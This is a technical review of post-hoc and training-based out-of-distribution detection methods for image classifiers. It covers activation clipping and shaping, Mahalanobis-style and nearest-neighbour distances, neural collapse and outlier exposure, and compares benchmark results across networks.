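Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, plotted the average activation of each unit in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet images but varied widely for iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, with a few units reaching very high values. These high activations can raise a class's logit even when most of the evidence for that class is missing. ReAct replaces each activation hⱼ with min(hⱼ, c), where c is a cap that 90% of ID activations fall below.

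In an invented example, a class has a weight of 1 on each of four units. An ID image with activations of 0.9, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.0 has a logit of 3.8. An OOD image with activations of 0.2, 0.1, 3.5 and 0.2 has a logit of 4.0, so it scores higher than the ID image. Capping each activation at 1 lowers the logit to 3.7 for the ID image and 1.5 for the OOD image.

On ImageNet, ReAct cut the energy score's FPR@95, averaged over four OOD datasets, from 58.4% to 31.4%. Sun and colleagues chose the clipping percentile using random noise images, not the test data. The result depends on this choice, and clipping at the 65th percentile gave an FPR@95 of 74.6%, worse than no clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, although an operator can avoid this by taking the class label from the unclipped features. The gain on CIFAR-10 was small, with FPR@95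 falling from 35.6% to 32.9%.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the spikes came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages and variances from the training data. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of OOD images, the spikes disappeared. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had spikes, and ReAct lowered their FPR@95 by 23.5 and 14.7 points, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

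To prove that lower activations lead to lower logits, they assumed that each class's weights have a positive sum. They noted that adding a constant to the whole of W achieves this without changing the classifier's output probabilities for any input, as long as activations aren't clipped. They found that this change improved detection when combined with ReAct. That would be strange if the energy score simply measured how common an image was in the training data, as the density claim holds.

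### ASH and SCALE: pruning and rescaling

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, went in nearly the opposite direction. Their method, ASH, removes the small activations and amplifies the large ones. The version called ASH-S treats each image separately:

1. Find the p-th percentile of the image's own activations. The best setting for ImageNet was p = 90.
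2. Set every activation below it to zero.
3. Multiply the remaining ones by exp(r), where r is the sum of the activations before pruning divided by the sum after.

Unlike ReAct, ASH needs no statistics from the training data. Djurisic and colleagues argued that large networks produce far more detailed representations than classification requires, so simplifying them should reduce accuracy only slightly and might help with other tasks. This argument explains why accuracy is largely preserved, but not why detection should improve.

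The table gives average FPR@95 on ImageNet for the same four OOD datasets. ASH-P is a version that prunes 60% of the activations and does not rescale.

| Method | ResNet-50 (%) | MobileNet-V2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Energy | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| Energy with ReAct | 31.4 | 45.0 |
| Energy with ASH-P | 50.3 | 57.2 |
| Energy with ASH-S | 22.8 | 38.7 |

ReAct and ASH-S both improved detection, though ReAct shrinks the largest activations and ASH-S enlarges them. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation based on the ratio r. This ratio is close to 1 when a few spikes account for most of an image's activation, because pruning the rest removes little. It is larger when the activation is spread over many units, as it tends to be for ID images.

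Suppose there are ten activations and pruning keeps the top two. An ID image has two activations of 3 and eight of 1, so r = 14/6 and exp(r) is about 10.3. An OOD image has two of 3 and eight of 0.25, so r = 8/6 and exp(r) is about 3.8. If both images started with the same largest logit, multiplying by exp(r) would make the ID image's almost three times as high as the OOD image's. ReAct uses the same difference by clipping the large activations.

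Pruning works against this. In the example, it removes 8/14 of the ID image's total activation but only 2/8 of the OOD image's, which narrows the gap. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the pruning. Their method, SCALE, computes r the same way and multiplies *all* the activations by exp(r). The predicted class stays the same, apart from any effect of the offsets b, which the method doesn't scale. They reported that SCALE and a companion training method raised AUROC by 1.85 points on near-OOD images and 0.74 points on far-OOD images on an ImageNet benchmark.

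The two papers' results on pruning conflict. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more, but in the table above ASH-P beats the plain energy score by 8 points on ResNet-50. Pruning may help on some combinations of data and settings and hurt on others. In both papers, rescaling accounts for most of the improvement, since adding it lowers FPR@95 from 50.3% to 22.8%, although the version with rescaling also prunes more heavily.

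### Results on newer networks

The explanation for SCALE assumes that activations are never negative and that OOD images produce spikes. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 tend to meet both conditions, but transformers such as ViT and Swin often do not. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested 16 existing scores on five combinations of network and training data. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets for each combination.

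| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Max logit | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| ReAct | 80.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 78.1 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 |

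Max logit and energy are almost interchangeable, as expected, since energy is a smoothed version of the maximum logit. Both beat MSP by 2 to 3 points on the convolutional networks, but energy is slightly worse than MSP on the two transformers. ASH drops below chance on ViT-B. ViT-B's activations are roughly symmetric around zero, so positive and negative values largely cancel in their sum. The ratio r is at least 1 when no activation is negative, but with this cancellation it can take almost any value.

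In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found worse failures on Swin-B. Averaged over five far-OOD datasets, AUROC was 81.8% for MSP, 62.5% for energy, 28.5% for SCALE and 16.5% for ASH-S. SCALE and ASH-S therefore usually scored OOD inputs as more in-distribution than the actual in-distribution inputs. On ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, the ranking of MSP, energy and SCALE reversed, with AUROCs of 74.3%, 87.3% and 88.1% respectively.

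With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the energy score's AUROC on Swin-B is 95.2% in *CORE* but 67.7% in *DAVIS*, although both 2026 papers use models trained on the same 1,000 classes. Different versions of the trained weights could explain the gap, since activation shaping in particular depends on the training recipe. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) had already cited earlier methods' poor transfer between architectures as a reason to develop a new one, which rescales the logits.

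A score computed only from the logits cannot detect feature changes that leave the logits unchanged. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 512 features and ten logits, so its features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that if the features of an ID image and an OOD image differ only along these directions, the two images have identical energy scores, however far apart their features are. Their remedies, which include an extra layer that reduces the number of features, require training.

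Hassan and colleagues find that information is also lost one step earlier. Each penultimate feature is usually the average of a unit's responses across the image, and averaging discards their peak and how much they varied. Adding the standard deviation to the average before applying SCALE lowered FPR@95 on ResNet-50 by about 8% of its previous value.

The discarded part of the features seems to be useful. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues removed from h(x) the component along the predicted class's weights, and measured how closely the remainder matched the direction typical of that class's training images. This measure alone outperformed the energy score on all three ImageNet networks, by 2 to 4 points of AUROC, but did worse on both CIFAR-100 networks. The sum of the two scores averaged 84.9% AUROC over the five networks, against 80.6% for energy alone.

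## Distance from the training features

A detector can compare h(x) with the features of the training images instead of using the logits, and flag any input that lies far from all of them. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known score of this kind. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean relative to the spread of the data.

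### Class means and a shared covariance

The detector needs one pass over the training images and no retraining.

1. Average the features of each class's training images to get a class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training image's features the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. Σ describes how features vary within a class, and all classes share it.
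3. For a test input, compute the squared distance to each class mean: d_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances and flip its sign, so that higher scores mean more familiar inputs: M(x) = −min_c d_c(x).

For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the detector stores ten means of 512 numbers each and one 512 × 512 matrix. The factor Σ⁻¹ divides the squared gap in each direction by the variance in that direction. A gap of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance where the variance is 4, and 16 where the variance is 0.25. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and TinyImageNet as OOD data, Lee and colleagues found that this distance worked better than Euclidean distance, which weights all directions equally.

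The score has a probabilistic reading. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, then half of M(x), plus a constant, is the log-density of the features under the nearest class. Multiplying out the distance shows how this model relates to the softmax:

−½ d_c(x) = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x) − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x)

The first two terms have the form of a logit, a weight vector times h(x) plus an offset. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore give the same form of classifier as the last layer. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

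A softmax classifier does not imply that each class's features are Gaussian, since many other feature distributions also lead to a softmax. As further evidence for the Gaussian fit, Lee and colleagues reported that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But good accuracy only requires the class clusters to be well separated. A detection threshold depends on the outer edge of each cluster, where a Gaussian can fit badly without reducing accuracy.

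The distance might add information to the logits through the last term of the expansion, which depends on the image but not on the class. MSP cancels any such term, and the energy score need not contain it either.

### The nudge, the layers and the 2018 results

Lee and colleagues also nudged each input as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises M(x) instead of the top probability. They computed class means, a covariance and a score M_ℓ(x) at the end of every block ℓ of the network, and combined the scores in a weighted sum, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). Scores from early blocks often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN, a set of scene photographs, from CIFAR-10 better than scores from the final features did.

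They fitted the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, and the OOD images came from the same dataset as the OOD test images. In effect, they trained a small classifier to recognise that particular OOD dataset. They used the same images to choose the size of the nudge. The table gives their results for a 34-layer ResNet with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data.

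| Score | FPR@95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 67.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 13.5 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis with nudge | 7.7 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis with weighted layers | 8.6 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6 | 99.1 |

The plain distance did worse than ODIN, but refinements that needed OOD images closed the gap. Because an operator might not have such images, Lee and colleagues also tuned the method on adversarial images, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR@95 then rose from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN and from 8.1% to 58.1% on SVHN. The SVHN result was worse than the 37.3% for ODIN tuned on real OOD images, although they wrote that their method still outperformed ODIN. None of the 18 combinations in their main table pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD test.

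Later researchers often left the intermediate layers out of the Mahalanobis score. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) did so because fitting the layer weights requires OOD data. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the layers and tested the score on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Its AUROC averaged 60.4% on near-OOD data and 73.9% on far-OOD data, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the energy score. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis score reached 77.4%, against 99.1% in 2018, although the networks also differed.

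Guglielmo and Masana found useful information in the middle layers of the network. They computed an energy score from the activations of every layer and used the true ID and OOD labels to pick the best one, which reached 90.3% on near-OOD data and 96.0% on far-OOD data. No single layer was best for every kind of OOD input, and in some of the good layers the OOD images had lower energy than the ID images. Without OOD examples, an operator would have to guess which layer to use and whether OOD inputs have higher or lower energy there.

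### Why close classes get lost, and the relative distance

A small difference can disappear in a long feature vector. Suppose that the features of a known class are Gaussian, with 512 dimensions. Each direction contributes about 1 to the squared distance of an ID image from its class mean, so the squared distance averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If a novel class has the same distribution but is shifted by five standard deviations in one direction, the shift adds 25 to the average squared distance. This is less than the ordinary spread of 32, and the AUROC is only about 70%. If the detector used only nine directions, including the shifted one, the AUROC would be about 99%. Li, Lu and colleagues later used an oracle to study such irrelevant directions in real networks.

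Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance. It requires one more Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, fitted to all the training features without regard to class. The relative distance is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to this global Gaussian:

r(x) = min_c d_c(x) − d₀(x)

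A high r(x) indicates an unfamiliar input. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the argument that a near-OOD detector should compare an input's likelihood under the class model with its likelihood under a general model, instead of relying on the class model alone.

An invented example shows the effect. It has two features and two equally common classes, with means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and a within-class variance of 1 on each axis. Σ is then the identity matrix, and d_c is the ordinary squared distance. The global mean is (0, 0). The global variance is 1 on the vertical axis and 10 on the horizontal axis, where the gap between the class means adds 9 to the within-class variance.

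| Input | Position | Nearest class, d_c | Global Gaussian, d₀ | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel, between the classes | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Known, but unusual | (3, 3) | 9 | 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Novel, on top of a class | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Novel, far up the vertical axis | (3, 6) | 36 | 0.9 + 36 = 36.9 | −0.9 |

The plain distance gives the novel input at (0, 0) and the known input at (3, 3) the same value. The relative distance gives them different values because the known input is unusual only along the vertical axis, along which the classes do not differ. An input's deviation along that axis adds the same amount to both of the distances that are subtracted to get the relative distance, so it cancels.

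Neither distance can detect the novel input at (3, 0). Its features are exactly those of a typical member of the class on the right, and by the plain distance it even counts as more familiar than the known input at (3, 3). The relative distance has a further drawback for inputs like the one at (3, 6), which is six standard deviations from the nearest class mean, because the subtraction removes all of that distance from the score.

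The cancellation is general because the global covariance is the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. The two distances therefore differ only along directions where the class means differ. CIFAR-10 has ten class means, which can differ along at most nine directions, so for a ResNet-18 with 512 features, the subtraction removes at least 503 directions.

These nine directions also determine the class probabilities under the Gaussian model. If the model were exact, the relative distance would add no information to the ten probabilities. In the two-feature example, the Gaussian model's logits are 4.5 and −13.5 at (3, 3) and −4.5 for both classes at (0, 0), so the energy score also ranks these two inputs correctly. Any advantage of the relative distance over the logits has to come from differences between the fitted Gaussians and the trained last layer.

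Ren and colleagues reported that the relative distance beat the plain one on several near-OOD tasks and was less sensitive to hyperparameters. The relative distance needs no retraining or OOD data. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that the plain distance performs poorly on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18. Dynamically adjusting the covariance matrix improved both distances on those tests, which suggests that the subtraction had not removed all the error in the fitted covariance.

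### Nearest neighbours and the leftover subspace

Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) avoids the Gaussian assumption. It scores an input by the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training feature vector, usually after scaling all vectors to length 1. It can therefore handle a class whose features form two separate clumps or a long curved shape. The drawback is that the detector has to store the training features, which take up about 10 GB for ImageNet and a ResNet-50.

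ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses part of the feature vector that the other scores mostly ignore:

1. Find the main subspace of the training features, the directions in which they vary most.
2. Split the test input's features into the part inside this subspace and the residual outside it. ID images should have a short residual, since the subspace was chosen to contain most of what they do.
3. Turn the length of the residual into one extra logit v, for an imaginary OOD class.
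4. Apply the softmax to all the logits, including v. The probability of the imaginary class measures how unfamiliar the input is.

That probability is exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(S(x))), where S(x) is the energy score, so ViM ranks inputs by v − S(x). In the running example with logits of 6, 4 and eight zeros, S(x) is 6.14. A short residual with v = 2 gives the imaginary class a probability of about 0.02, and a long one with v = 8 gives it about 0.87. An input with confident logits can therefore still be flagged if its features have a large component in directions where the training images' features have almost none.

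### Features of very different lengths

The Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others, and classification accuracy does not predict which. Müller and Hein compared two ImageNet transformers on NINCO, a near-OOD set of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. The FPR@95 was 31.3% for a ViT-B with 84.5% accuracy and 58.2% for a SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy.

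They traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, almost all vectors have nearly the same length, because the random variations in the many directions average out. The lengths of the SwinV2-B features instead varied widely, both within and between classes, while those of the ViT-B features were roughly what a Gaussian would predict.

As a result, the distance on the SwinV2-B mostly tracked the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image was ID. Longer vectors received larger distances, and many OOD images had short vectors. Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the features of OOD images, which improved detection when they stretched the vectors and worsened it when they shrank them. This also explains why the detector accepted plain black or single-coloured images as ID in earlier tests, since such images produce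 weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only a vector's direction affects its score. Normalization also made the covariances of the individual classes more alike. Müller and Hein's measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 for the ViT-B, where it was already low. Mahalanobis++ consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* likewise finds that the plain distance can succeed on one vision model and fail on a similar one, and relates this to two measurable properties of the features.

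### Two scores from 2026

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, built on Mahalanobis++ by using the distances to all the classes. An ID image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from all the others. An OOD image tends to have more even distances. Suppose that two images are both at a distance of 4 from the nearest of four classes, but that the other three distances are 20 for one image and 10 for the other. The nearest-class distance cannot separate the two images. The variance of the four distances is 48 for the first image and 6.75 for the second, and MahaVar treats the second as less familiar:

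score(x) = −min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

The weight α has to be tuned, and Kim and Yoon did this on OpenOOD's validation images. For ImageNet, those images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of their five test sources. The table gives their results as AUROC / FPR@95, averaged over the OOD datasets. The ImageNet column also averages over three models: a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

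| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (%) | ImageNet, three networks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 90.1 / 39.8 | 80.3 / 78.3 | 73.6 / 70.2 |
| KNN | 91.8 / 45.7 | 78.4 / 78.7 | 83.4 / 63.1 |
| ViM | 90.1 / 57.5 | 79.2 / 77.9 | 85.9 / 54.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 / 66.5 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 80.2 / 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 / 49.6 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 87.8 / 47.4 |
| MahaVar | 91.1 / 45.6 | 83.8 / 68.0 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

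Dividing by the length accounts for 7.5 of the 8.4 points of AUROC gained over the plain distance on ImageNet. The variance term adds about one point, and as a score by itself it reached only 59.9%. On CIFAR-10, the energy score still has the lowest FPR@95 in the table. On SSB-Hard, the harder of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, MahaVar reached an AUROC of 73.0%, compared with 70.8% for MSP, but still accepted 76% of the OOD images at the usual threshold.

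In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues argue that a distance in the full feature space mixes how confident the classifier is with whether the image resembles members of its class. They measure confidence with the energy score, and resemblance with the residual score described in the previous section, which measures how well the leftover features match the typical direction for the predicted class. CORE standardises both scores using their means and standard deviations on ID data, then adds them. A low value of either can mark an input as OOD. The two scores were only weakly correlated, with coefficients of 0.30 for the ResNet-18 on SVHN and 0.40 for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, a near-OOD set, so one often detected inputs that the other missed.

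The table extends the earlier comparison on the same five networks and eight OOD datasets each.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet | Average AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNN | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
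| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

CORE has the best average, but it leads Mahalanobis++ by only 0.2 points on the ViT-B and is level with it on the Wide ResNet. ComboOOD, which sums Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, does much better than either on the two CIFAR-100 networks, with 87.7% and 85.1%, but drops to 71.2% on the ViT-B.

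KNN's 44.8% on the ViT-B, which is below chance, is partly due to the test conditions. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gave every method about 1% of the training images, or 13 per class. KNN's score fell to 37.0% with 10% of the images, then rose to 77.8% with the full training set. Yang and colleagues blame hubness, a tendency in high dimensions for a few training points to be the nearest neighbours of many inputs, which makes OOD images seem to have close neighbours. CORE's AUROC changed by less than a point between 1% and 100% of the data because it estimates only one direction per class.

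The advantage of distance scores depends on the dataset. With a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, Mahalanobis++ reached 89.7% on SVHN, against 83.5% for the energy score. On CIFAR-10, the closest of the eight OOD datasets, Mahalanobis++ reached 71.6%, CORE 77.4% and the energy score 79.2%. Yang and colleagues accept this as a limit of any score that measures resemblance to a class, because when novel classes are very similar to the known ones, their leftover features also point in the same directions. The input at (3, 0) illustrates the same problem. On the Swin-B, however, CORE scored 83.1% on SSB-Hard and the energy score 79.1%, so distance-like information does not always fail on near-OOD data.

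### Neural collapse

All these distances depend on how tightly the network clusters its features. Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of clustering in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It appears when training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training images. Kim and Yoon list its four parts:

- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
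- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, every pair of means forms an angle of about 96 degrees.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Real networks show this tendency well before it is complete. Its effect on detection depends on where the features of novel classes fall. If the within-class variance in the two-feature example shrinks from 1 to 0.25, the squared distance of the novel input at (0, 0) rises from 9 to 36, making that input much easier to detect. The input at (3, 0) stays at a distance of 0. Stronger clustering could even hurt detection if training that pulls the features of apples together also pulls those of unseen pears towards them.

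Kim and Yoon formalise the favourable case by assuming that every ID image lies within a fixed radius of its class mean and that the means are evenly spread. They prove that an ID image then has a higher variance of squared distances than any OOD image whose features point far enough away from all the class means. This condition excludes the hard cases, because the features of a novel class that resembles a known one tend to point towards the known class's mean. A stronger theorem covers every OOD image, but it assumes that ID images differ from their class mean only in directions that the class means span, which Kim and Yoon call an idealised limit. They checked a weaker, average version of this assumption, and it held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes.

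The number of features matters because spreading C class means evenly requires at least C − 1 dimensions. ViT-B has 768 features, too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The variance term added 0.3 points of AUROC on ViT-B, compared with 1.2 points on both the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B. These results fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence for it because they come from only three networks, which differ in many other ways.

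Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, argues by contrast that tightening class clusters can harm OOD detection. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The detector used a small network, trained on SVHN images and random noise, to combine a Mahalanobis distance on normalised features from two layers with two other measures. With CenterLoss, accuracy was slightly higher, but average AUROC over three OOD datasets was 93.7%, compared with 94.8% without it. Ray suggests that squeezing the clusters leaves less room between them for OOD images to stand out and makes the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably.

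The 1.2-point difference comes from a single random seed. When Ray trained the CenterLoss version with five seeds, its average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and the best seed reached 94.5%. Ray never repeated the version without CenterLoss. Ray also removed from CIFAR-100 all the classes that resemble CIFAR-10's, such as bears and foxes, so the experiment does not test the near-OOD inputs for which the loss of detail should matter most. Ray used two of the three test sources, SVHN and noise, to help train the detector, although leaving SVHN out hardly changed the average for the CenterLoss version.

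By contrast, Ray cites Haas and colleagues, who found that normalising the features during training brings on collapse earlier and improves detection. Müller and Hein report the link to collapse as a hypothesis of Haas and colleagues. Both findings could be right, since normalising features and adding a centring loss change the network in different ways, and either can affect detection for reasons unrelated to how tight the clusters become. Neither finding shows what happens to a class like the pears. Testing that would require networks collapsed to different degrees, several seeds for each, and test classes close to the known ones.

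## Training with outlier examples

Outlier exposure (OE) changes how the classifier is trained, so it is not a post-hoc method. The network trains on its usual labelled images and on a second set of images, the outliers, which are meant to belong to none of its classes. It learns to make uncertain predictions on the outliers. A score such as MSP or the energy score then ranks the inputs, as in post-hoc detection. Because OE uses the same scores, benchmarks often list it beside the post-hoc methods, but it requires retraining or fine-tuning the network, which some operators cannot do.

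### The uniform target

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed the method. For a classifier with K classes, they add one term to the ordinary cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · H(x′), where H(x′) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)

Here x is a training image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and λ is the weight of the new term. H is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and a uniform one. Its minimum, log K, occurs when the network gives all K classes the same probability.

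Suppose an outlier produces the logits of the running example, 6 for cat, 4 for dog and eight zeros. H is then 5.14, while equal probabilities for all ten classes would give log 10, or 2.30. A gradient step moves each logit in proportion to 1/K − pₖ, so it lowers the cat logit by 0.77 units and the dog logit by 0.02, and raises each of the other eight by 0.10.

Replacing log p(k | x′) with zₖ − S(x′), where S is the energy score, gives a simpler form:

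H(x′) = S(x′) − z̄

The logit changes in the example sum to zero, so a step on the logits leaves the mean logit z̄ unchanged. Pushing an outlier towards a uniform prediction therefore amounts to lowering its energy score. This also suggests that MSP is not the best score for a network trained this way. When Hendrycks and colleagues ranked inputs by H instead, the average AUROC of their TinyImageNet classifier rose from 92.2% to 95.5%, but on CIFAR-10 it changed by only 0.1 points.

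### The 2018 experiments

For most image tests, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet normally and then fine-tuned a copy with the extra term for ten epochs. The text classifiers were small recurrent networks, fine-tuned for two epochs. The extra term's weight, λ, was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They chose the image value using noise and distorted ID images, such as photographs cut into 16 patches and shuffled, rather than the test datasets, which Liang and colleagues had used to tune ODIN.

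The outliers came from large, general collections. For small images, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of pictures scraped from the web. For larger images, they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, with the ImageNet-1K images removed. For text classifiers, they were sentences from Wikipedia.

Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class, so the last column of the table gives the share of *ID* inputs rejected when the rule detects 95% of the OOD images, or 90% of the OOD texts. These rates are not comparable with the FPR@95 figures in the earlier sections.

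| Training data | Outliers | AUROC, MSP → OE (%) | ID inputs rejected, MSP → OE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | Tiny Images | 98.0 → 100.0 | 6.3 → 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 89.3 → 97.8 | 34.9 → 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 73.1 → 87.9 | 62.7 → 38.5 |
| TinyImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 → 92.2 | 66.3 → 14.0 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 → 90.6 | 63.5 → 28.2 |
| 20 newsgroup topics | Wikipedia | 82.7 → 97.7 | 42.4 → 4.9 |
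| 50 question types | Wikipedia | 82.1 → 99.3 | 43.5 → 0.8 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia | 61.6 → 89.3 | 74.9 → 27.3 |

These figures are averages over up to ten test datasets each, which for images include noise and computer-generated blobs. Much of the gain on Places365 came from the blobs, on which AUROC rose from 42% to 100%. On the test dataset closest to Places365, which contains 69 other scene categories, AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%, and the share of ID images rejected stayed at about 87%.

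With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the new ones, OE raised AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%, but with the datasets swapped, it raised AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The second gain may have been smaller because a network with a hundred known classes has more of them close to the new ones. For example, CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has cars and trucks.

Fine-tuning with the outliers raised the CIFAR-10 error rate slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with them took longer, but it lowered the error rate to 4.26% and also improved detection.

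Hendrycks and colleagues applied the same idea to PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, trained on CIFAR-10. Using its density as the score gave an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN, because the model usually assigned house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. After two epochs of training that pushed the density of outliers below that of ID images, the AUROC rose to 75.8%.

### Which outliers helped

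Adding noise to training images was the easiest way to make outliers, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Outliers generated by a GAN (generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images) worked slightly better, raising the CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real images then raised it to 97.2%.

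In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the variety of outlier examples mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes got an average AUPR of 78.5%. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes hardly helped. Cutting the Tiny Images outlier set to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

The effect of the outliers' closeness to the training data is harder to assess. In the text experiments, cleaning up the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training texts improved detection a lot. Without the cleaning, the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues and learned little else. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave extra weight to the most difficult outliers, those closest to the training data, detection improved on the hardest OOD inputs and got slightly worse on noise.

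### Two energy margins

OE controls only the shape of the prediction on outliers. A network that gave every class a logit of 10 would have a perfectly uniform prediction and still an energy score of 12.3. Liu and colleagues put the limits on the energy itself. Their extra loss term is

max(0, a − S(x))² + max(0, S(x′) − b)²

The first part of the term applies to ID images and is zero when their score is above a. The second applies to outliers and is zero when their score is below b. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used a = 23 and b = 5, and gave the term a weight of 0.1. An ID image with a score of 11.2 contributes (23 − 11.2)², or about 139, while an outlier with a score of 7.1 contributes (7.1 − 5)², or about 4.4. At the start of fine-tuning, the term therefore mainly raises the scores of ID images.

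Unlike OE, this term moves the mean logit, because a gradient step that raises S raises every logit a little. It also constrains the level of the energy score, at least on the two sets of training images, whereas cross-entropy leaves that level free.

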